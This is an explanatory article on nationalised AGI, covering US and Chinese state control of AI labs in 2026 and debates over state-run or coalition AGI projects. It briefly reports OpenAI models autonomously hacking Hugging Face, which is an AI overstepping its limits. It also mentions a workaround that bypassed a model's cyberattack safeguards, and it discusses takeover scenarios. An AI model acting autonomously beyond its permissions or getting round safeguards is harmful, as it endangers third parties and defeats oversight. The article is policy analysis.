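# Nationalised AGI and the risk of one superpower imposing its values on the world

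## What nationalised AGI means and how far states have gone

Nationalised AGI is artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose development and use a government controls, whether or not it owns the company that built it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive work. In practice, the discussion concerns the governments of the United States and China, because the companies closest to building AGI work under one or the other. Other countries have reason to follow it closely, because a state that controlled AGI might gain power over people who had no part in building it and no vote on how it behaves.

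Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. One supposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI, and each improvement speeds up that research. If that happened, a lead of a few months could grow much larger, which is why people who don't mind a government owning a railway worry about one owning this technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A country could be far richer and better armed than its rivals and still fall short of that.

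The US government now uses one of these words differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "AI", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The new label covers all kinds of AI and does not change the definition above.

### Degrees of control

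How much a government controls a model depends on whether it can decide who uses the model, what its makers train it to do, and who has access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

| Form of control | Who may use the model | What the makers train it to do | Who sees the weights |
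|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The company chooses; a licensing rule lets the state delay or block a release | The company decides, within legal limits and after any tests the law requires | The company, and inspectors if the law admits them |
| Procurement conditions | The state sets the terms of its own use only | The state can ask for a special version; the company can decline the contract | The company, and whoever hosts the state's version |
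| Equity stake | The company chooses, unless the shares carry a veto or board seats | The company decides, with the same exception | The company |
| Compulsory orders | The state can demand service for itself or cut other users off | The state can demand changes, if the courts let it | The company, unless an order demands a copy |
| Ownership | The state chooses, as the owner | The state decides | The state and the staff it clears |
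| Central project | The state chooses, and no other domestic lab may train a rival | The state decides for the country's most advanced AI as a whole | A small circle with security clearance |

The rows run from the lightest legal form to the heaviest, but the form does not always match how much power a government has over a company. A 5% shareholding can leave a government with no say, while a single compulsory order can make a company lose all its customers for a model overnight. American officials discussed shareholdings of that size in 2026, and they issued an order of that kind.

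### The United States in December 2026

The US government owns no frontier lab (a company that trains the most advanced models) and runs no central project. On paper, even its regulation is thin. The main document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. A vague reference to future laws leaves room for tougher rules. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the pact as voluntary, and Basu read it as telling the industry to police itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed and told reporters it was only "a start". None of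 the accepted controls gives officials the right to choose a model's users, direct its training or hold its weights.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the US administration was dictating which companies could obtain new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to allies that depend on American AI. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the companies were preparing safety measures in secret, while lawmakers attacked the strategy as ad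 hoc. Some lawmakers instead want an explicit power, and a bipartisan bill described in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (Law360) would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors pointed to an incident in which OpenAI models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face on their own.

#### The Anthropic dispute

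Governments can use procurement to control AI, and this year that led to a revealing dispute in the United States. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the defence secretary), instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, which was already supplying a version of its model Claude for national security work, gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. According to the order, Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Once a government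 has a model running on its own systems, the supplier may have little left to rely on except the wording of the contract and a court's willingness to enforce it.

Governments can also use procurement to influence a model's output. According to AGORA's summary, the government's *2025 AI Action Plan* combines revised purchasing guidelines with the promotion of free speech in AI systems.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Congress passed that law in 1950 to raise production for the Korean War (Bloomberg, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat*, 2026). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticises presidents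 of both parties for having since stretched it into a general tool of economic intervention.

The Biden administration had already used the Act to make AI developers report their safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Hegseth's threat went much further, since he proposed to make a company provide a service on terms it had rejected. He did not carry it out. By the Friday of that week the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation, as Lawfare reported, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. It is unclear whether a court would let a president use the Act to force a company to retrain a model.

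Anthropic sued, and in August it won on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The judge also noted that the government had been inconsistent, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, yet days later the government called the company a danger to it. The ruling leaves the department free to buy its AI elsewhere. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected an appeal and noted that Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation, under a different statute, in another court.

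#### Export controls

On 12 June the government went further, using a different legal tool to direct Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented.

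The two sides disagreed about how serious the cause was. Anthropic said the officials had a narrow concern, a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyberattack abilities. A finding like that gives a government an ordinary security reason to act.

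The American government cut off every foreign user of a leading model without owning any shares in Anthropic, the company that made it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Congress had not required these commitments by law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over the contract, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on companies that do not cooperate, The Information reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export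 Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

#### Proposals for public stakes

In the same month, on 5 June, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Only days before, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had argued for a much larger public stake of 50%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, took Trump's words as an endorsement of the same logic. PYMNTS headlined this unusual agreement in *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). On 22 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still pursuing the idea and wanted ordinary Americans to profit from it.

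OpenAI's own executives suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, a stake worth $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, floated the idea of each leading AI company giving 5% to American sovereign funds. In early July the talks were at an early stage, and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

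The size of the government's stake may matter less than the rights attached to it. Deutscher noted that the government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures and some other business decisions. It was unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for something similar. A plain 5% stake would bring in dividends, while a golden share with a veto over model releases would give the government real control for almost no money. A 50% stake with full voting rights would come close to ownership.

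Some of the autumn's demands from outside government went beyond stakes in AI companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urged the American left to expropriate the companies. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued that Washington must take responsibility for the security of frontier labs instead of leaving it to private business judgment. They did not call for public ownership, but a government that took charge of the labs' security would probably end up deciding who could access the model weights.

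### China by the same standard

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies too. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have private founders and outside shareholders, and DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. But the state and the Communist Party have more ways to intervene in them than the US government has with American developers. Since August 2023, China has required any company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, under rules that also govern the content the model may generate. This amounts to a licensing system, and unlike the American one, its basic rules are public.

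Chinese company law requires businesses to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more full members work. It is hard to judge from outside how far these organisations steer research decisions. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese lab could in principle object to a demand from the military, but it is hard to picture one suing the defence ministry and winning, as Anthropic did in California.

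The Chinese state invests heavily in technology companies, and even a small stake can give it a say in how a company is run. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2024 the government launched the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, and in January 2025 investors including that fund set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. City governments also invest in individual developers. In 2025 Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a Beijing company that builds language models.

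A state can also keep its AI researchers at home, which controls knowledge that export rules on chips and weights don't cover. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how widely the limits applied. The American government has not restricted its AI researchers' travel in this way, although its June order locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of two of the company's models.

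On this evidence, neither China nor the United States has nationalised AGI or announced a central project. China has a more complete set of means of state control and faces fewer obstacles from courts. The United States has improvised more in public during 2026, and its officials have shown that they can cut off foreigners' access at a few hours' notice.

### The worry and the main responses to it

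The worry is that a state will gain control of AGI, use it to dominate other countries through wealth or force, and then spread its own values among people who never chose them. Each step can happen without the next. A government might take over its labs and find that rivals catch up within a year, or it might dominate the world economy and leave other people's laws, schools and religions alone. The events of 2026 are evidence about control at home, but much weaker evidence about dominance or the spread of values.

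People who take the worry seriously have drawn four different conclusions. Some want a state-run project, so that a trusted government reaches AGI before a hostile one. Others want a coalition of democracies to build AGI, so that allies share the technology and the decisions. A third group prefers several competing projects that can keep one another in check. The fourth view, which is especially persuasive in countries that will not build their own AGI, is that no single state should hold such power.

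## The case for a state-run project

National security thinkers and writers on the left agree on little, but both want the American government to take charge of advanced AI. The former fear that a rival state will build or steal superintelligence first, while the latter fear the people who own the AI companies. National security thinkers would restrict access to the technology and some on the left would open it to everyone, so no single project could satisfy both groups.

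### The security case

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control AI smarter than people until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, which remains the best-known statement of the security case.

Aschenbrenner begins with military power. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he recalls the Gulf War, when an American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence would put billions of automated scientists to work and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a country two or three years ahead would have the same advantage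 the coalition had. He thinks this advantage would hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

The calculation depends on that tenfold speed-up. Without it, a three-year lead in AI would amount to only three years of ordinary progress, and armies have survived being that far behind. Aschenbrenner grants that the limits of science and practical frictions could slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage requires nothing "godlike".

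Aschenbrenner then argues that companies can't keep such a technology secret. *Lock Down the Labs* points out that a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the spending. Research ideas are even easier to leak, since an employee could pass some of them on in conversation. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 in 2024, on a scale where level 3 would stop North Korea and level 4 would give a lab some chance against the strongest states. He cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal a private lab's weights even after a crash security programme, if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the odds down to single digits.

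Part of the security problem is that commercial competition discourages labs from adopting strict measures. If these slowed research by 10%, a lab that adopted them would fall behind its competitors, even though the country would be better off with 90% of the speed and its secrets intact. A government can require every lab to adopt them at once. It can also vet staff, jail people who leak and guard data centres like military bases. But the government's own security record is a weak point. Aschenbrenner's list of successful hacks by states includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He admits that the record is imperfect but replies that nobody else has the powers or the experience.

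He fears what China, as a dictatorship, could do with a lead in AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse orders. Obedient robots would remove that check, and he thinks the Chinese Communist Party could then make its rule permanent. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers democracy as a system that can experiment and correct its mistakes. He also wants the democracies well ahead for safety. With a two-year lead, they could stop for six months to check that their AI was under control, but a two-month lead would leave no time for that.

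In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive should not be in charge of AGI, because that person might become powerful enough to overthrow the government. Americans keep nuclear weapons in check through laws, courts, elected officials and generals who refuse illegal orders, rather than by giving several companies an arsenal each. He trusts these checks because they have lasted for centuries. He writes that the labs' own governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

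He gives little detail on how the checks would work inside the project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was kept secret even from the vice president. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds some detail, proposing compulsory reports when computing power passes set thresholds, protection for whistleblowers, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could start.

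Aschenbrenner has in mind contracts, or a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government, much like Boeing's relationship with the Pentagon. He doesn't expect the state to buy the labs, and private firms would develop civilian uses once the danger had passed. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, nonetheless calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. The label fits because the state would control the technology no matter who owned the labs.

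### What the plan offers other countries

The model for including close allies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their role in chipmaking, and other NATO members for their industry. Allies would formally share in the decisions. The precedent is discouraging, because Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear information in 1946.

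The American-led group would offer other states a deal based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with these states, including non-democracies, and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on AI with military uses. China would receive a similar offer, with a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs, once it was clear that the United States would win. Aschenbrenner wants Washington to enforce the rules if necessary.

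Brazil or Indonesia might benefit from this bargain. But neither could hold the United States to its promise, because each would have given up the one technology that could let it match the United States.

### How his forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner insisted that he was mainly predicting, not recommending, that the government would end up in charge of AGI development, whether people liked it or not. Several of the dates in his forecast have now arrived.

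| Forecast of June 2024 | When he expected it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Before the government steps in | Partly true: the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models |
| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | True, and earlier than he expected |
| Key breakthroughs leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | No public proof |
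| The leading labs "voluntarily" merge | By 2027 or 2028 | No sign of it |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | By 2027 or 2028 | No sign of it |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | By 2027 or 2028 | No such coalition |
| The government has its own AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due, and none announced |

The idea of a state-run project reached Washington quickly. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) later cited this recommendation in defending the security case. By early 2026 Altman was publicly wondering whether it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

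He was right that officials would try to control the labs, as Hegseth's threat against Anthropic and the June export order showed. He has so far been wrong about the form this would take, since the government has worked from outside through orders and contracts, and the companies remain competitors. His forecast about leaks is the hardest to judge. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the frontier labs as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, but that is an assessment, not a documented theft. China's progress doesn't prove leaks either, since good engineers and published research could also explain it.

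His dates for political events depend on AGI arriving by about 2027. That forecast looks less rash now than it did when Kannegieter (2024) objected, in *AI Timelines and National Security*, that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### The White House's stated aims

The administration shares Aschenbrenner's wish for American supremacy but has chosen other means. In January the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), named after the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council asks whether AI will cause a second divergence, and describes the government as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance" and seeking "global dominance through technology exports". It describes doing this through private innovation, new infrastructure and deregulation, without a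 central project.

The council uses Europe as a cautionary example. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, and between 2013 and 2024 it attracted roughly $50 billion of private AI investment, against more than $470 billion in the United States. The council also praises Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the members' economies have grown by an average of 2.5%, compared with 1.1% for the G7. That comparison proves little about the partnership, which began only in December 2025, after the growth had occurred. Pax Silica also differs from Aschenbrenner's coalition of democracies because Qatar is not a democracy.

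In a White House paper on AI dominance, the council collects forecasts in which AI raises national output by anything from 1% to more than 45%. It cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that AI able to do all human work could make the economy grow by 45% a year, but it excludes AGI, the technology most likely to produce dominance, from the paper's scope. The paper is still useful as evidence of what officials want. Countries that fall behind economically because of AI would first experience American dominance as customers for American technology.

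### The public-ownership case

On the American left, Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He points to Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman argues that either people like Hubinger are building an extinction machine or such forecasts are a fraud that inflates a bubble, and that the public cannot find out which, though the owners look unfit in both cases.

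Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. He says it would let regulators block a model's release only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. He is wrong to describe this threshold as permission to kill 50 people, but it's fair to ask why a company is drafting the threshold for its own regulator.

In his follow-up of 2 November, Ackerman called this "a sovereignty question" and proposed nationalisation under the Defense Production Act. He would pay the owners nothing, whereas France paid generous compensation when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Withholding compensation would probably fail in court, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property.

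*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), first published in *The Guardian* in August, proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, think this could happen because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free Chinese and open-source models that are only slightly worse. The government would then split the companies' work in two. Research would go to something like a national laboratory under Congress, and the data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners, like a water company. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

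Writing in *Foreign Policy* in 2023, advocates of a state-run project conceded that the US government was "by no means a perfect beacon of transparency" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023), but they considered the companies a greater risk. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to develop AI in humanity's interest, but in the advocates' view the market turned both labs into ordinary corporations that guard their investors' money. Better executives would face the same market pressure. A public agency answers to Congress, which can question its managers and cut its budget, and voters can replace members of Congress.

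*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) extends that reasoning to public shareholdings, warning that a government with money in AI companies would adopt policies to protect its investment. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, by contrast, Senator Sanders expects voting shares to give the public a direct role in decisions.

Schneier and Sanders want public labs to make useful tools, use less computing power and publish their models. They call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful and anti-social", so their plan might not produce nationalised AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks an open American superintelligence would help China, which could copy it and then build more data centres than the United States.

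On the left, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) presents AI as a weapon of class war, designed to make labour cheaper, and argues that nationalisation does nothing to change this. On the right, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI tsar, warned that a central government AI would have "totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior", according to Fortune (2026). Sacks feared that it would be used against conservatives, and people on the left could now fear that it would be used against them. Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge "regardless of the Administration", and the officials who currently hold the power Ackerman recommends using have threatened Anthropic with it.

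Foreigners get little attention in either case for state control. Schneier and Sanders write about Congress, taxpayers and ratepayers. Ackerman wants "the people" to win, and he hopes the American left will bring that about. Aschenbrenner has a plan for the rest of the world, but it is meant to stop rivals and keep order, and most countries would have no part in running the project. A ChatGPT user in Nairobi can't vote for OpenAI's board or for Congress, so nationalisation would give her no new say, and it could take away the little influence she has as a customer. She might benefit from the open models Schneier and Sanders want, but under Aschenbrenner's plan she would have to wait for any benefit until Washington decided the emergency was over.

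### Whether the contest creates the danger

The main reply to Aschenbrenner is that treating AI as a national contest helps create the danger he describes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases this reply on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that people would normally reject. The number of deaths doesn't decide which issues are treated as security threats. Nobody expects a country to bomb a power station across the border because its air pollution kills ten of the country's citizens a year, but if a missile kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option.

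The essay draws on Nathan Sears (2023), who studied ten possible threats to humanity, from atomic energy to the ozone hole. He found that great powers tended to fail when they treated a threat as a matter of national survival, and did better when they agreed that it threatened everyone. If the same holds for AI, Aschenbrenner's prediction could be partly self-fulfilling. Officials who believe that survival depends on winning will race, even if no serious competitor exists yet. Once they are racing, they will see a pause for safety as surrender, so they may never use their lead to improve safety in the way he hopes.

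*Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". The count shows an emphasis, but that emphasis could be right. Sears's cases are better evidence, although they leave cause and effect open. Governments may have seen the atomic bomb as a national matter because they were already bitter rivals, and the rivalry alone may have ruined the chances of cooperation. The essay also counts nuclear non-proliferation as at least a partial victory for the view that all of humanity needs protection, while Aschenbrenner attributes it to American military power and an attractive offer to other states.

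A defender would say that China would compete with the United States whatever Americans wrote about the rivalry, since Beijing was already putting state money into chips. Aschenbrenner also argues that an AI treaty would be unstable, because a country that secretly got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals in the 1980s, neither could gain much by cheating because each kept thousands of warheads.

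Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a treaty "fanciful", but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust each other, the agreement includes verification. Whether this answers his objection depends on how quickly inspectors could detect a violation.

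The instability Aschenbrenner describes is also a problem for his own plan. He acknowledges that if a few months can decide everything, a country that sees its rival pulling ahead has a strong reason to attack first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted in Outlook Business, object that a Manhattan Project assumes rivals "will acquiesce" when they could act to prevent it.

So far Washington has embraced the AI race but has not set up a state-run project. The White House paper combines Trump's vow to win the race with deregulation, and the AI Now Institute complains that arms-race logic makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic. This should trouble Aschenbrenner as well as his critics, because he wanted the sense of danger to lead to tight security and time for safety work.

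### The same argument from Beijing

Most of the argument in *Situational Awareness* would still hold if the United States and China swapped places. If superintelligence decides wars, China has the same reason to build it, and the country that is behind has more reason to be afraid. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that any state that controls a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its peers. Chinese labs also have reason to worry about foreign spies. *Situational Awareness* includes the infiltration of an isolated atomic weapons programme in its list of successful state hacks. This is probably a reference to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel.

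A Chinese strategist could cite the White House's phrase "global dominance" and the June export order as proof of hostile American intentions. The strategist could also cite Aschenbrenner's plan, which would offer China terms only after China had lost. The Communist Party has controlled China's army since before it governed the country, and would claim that it needs no new chain of command.

The argument about correcting mistakes applies to an American project but not to a Chinese one. Americans can vote their government out or sue it, as Anthropic did. Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, and courts constrain his government less. This is a good reason for Americans to prefer an American project, but a weaker one for everyone else, because American elections and courts mainly protect Americans. For example, the foreign customers who lost access in June had no part in the deal that restored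 it.

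## The case for sharing or dividing control

If the checks on an American project mainly protect Americans, one remedy is to share control with other governments. Another is to leave AGI with several competing companies, so that no one controls all of it. Many supporters of both ideas take an intelligence explosion as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, but they don't trust a single state to manage it.

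### From AGI project to world government

The fullest argument for a coalition is in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence. It begins by observing that any builder of AGI must decide who chooses the model constitution, the written principles an AI learns to follow in training, and who rules on cases those principles leave unclear. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If the AI reliably obeys, the board controls what it does and what later systems do.

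If an intelligence explosion follows, the board might command machines that could do more than 99% of the economy's work, raise an army quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It could also sabotage anyone else's attempt at superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative but plausible. The board could still give power back, for instance by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to. It would be a world government in practice, even if its founders had not intended that.

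Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government starts out far stronger and can take it over. A government project has no such superior, but foreign states could still threaten war, or withhold the equipment that chip factories need, until the project shared its model weights. A coalition that included the chipmaking countries would be harder to threaten. Outsiders would therefore be least able to resist the arrangement that Forethought trusts most with this power.

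The argument depends on the size of the intelligence explosion. If competitors caught up within a year, the board would be running an ordinary research laboratory and would not need a constitution designed for ruling the world.

### Why several governments, and why only democracies

Forethought prefers governments to companies for much the same reason as Aschenbrenner. Corporate boards exist to run businesses, and nobody has tested how they handle political power. Forethought also expects a government to step in eventually, and fears that the government would act hastily and without its allies.

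One argument for putting several governments in charge is that if one turns authoritarian, the others can resist. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to agree before that could happen, the chance would be 0.2 to the power of four, or 0.16%. This calculation assumes that the leaders act independently, but the same recession or political movement can affect several democracies at once, and a strong member can put pressure on weak ones. If all four leaders always acted the same way, the chance would still be 20%.

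The first argument for leaving out non-democracies is feasibility. A body run by the whole world would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for one might persuade Washington to go ahead alone. Forethought adds that a coalition of democracies would already capture most of the gain in moral diversity. The argument it ranks as its most controversial is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought the military or a strong leader could govern their own country well. In the eight countries it thought most likely to take part, the figure was 31%.

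The survey is real, but Forethought's 64% figure should be interpreted carefully. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, with national figures from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The median matches Forethought's figure for likely members only by coincidence. A median counts India and Sweden equally, whereas Forethought probably weighted countries by population, though it doesn't explain its calculation. India has roughly two-fifths of the people in the countries surveyed, so it may account for much of the contrast between 64% and 31%.

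The figures are also a poor reason to exclude dictatorships, because Pew Research Center didn't poll China or Russia. Support was highest in India, Indonesia and Mexico, which all hold multiparty elections. The roughly 31,000 respondents were judging how to run their own countries, and when Pew asked an open question about how to improve their democracy, almost none suggested replacing it. Some people in the likely member countries also favoured one of the authoritarian systems, including 47% of people in Britain with below-median incomes and 38% of Americans under 30.

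Deciding which countries count as democracies is hard too. Forethought relied on classifications by the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems. Two months later, V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* found that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains that V-Dem still counts it as an electoral democracy, with free and fair elections but weakened checks and balances. The United States would therefore still qualify for the coalition, but its share of the votes is a concern if the reason for putting democracies in charge is that they restrain their leaders.

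### A coalition with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. They would pay for the project, hire one or more companies to do the work and ban the training of frontier models outside it.

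The draft treaty is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite network from the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project because AGI, like satellites, will probably have mainly commercial uses. Members of Intelsat bought shares and voted roughly in proportion to them, and the treaty would divide shares and votes in the new organisation in a similar way.

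| Holder | Share of equity | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Settles most questions alone |
| Other eight founders | 15% between them | Any four can block a major decision |
| Countries in good standing | 10% between them | A board seat only above 1% of the investment |
| Later investors | 23% | Votes for countries, none for companies |

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include limits on the model constitution, the release of weights and the choice of which countries are "in good standing". The United States could block any of them but could not pass one alone. It could make all other decisions without a partner, so the reassuring calculation about four leaders applies only to the major ones.

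In its note on world government, Forethought recommended fixed votes weighted towards larger countries. If votes followed population, a country could seize power by creating millions of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. If every country had an equal vote, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed weights could become badly out of proportion as populations changed. The treaty weights votes by investment, which favours the United States further. It would hold 78% of the founders' equity, whereas votes based on population would give it about 45% of the total.

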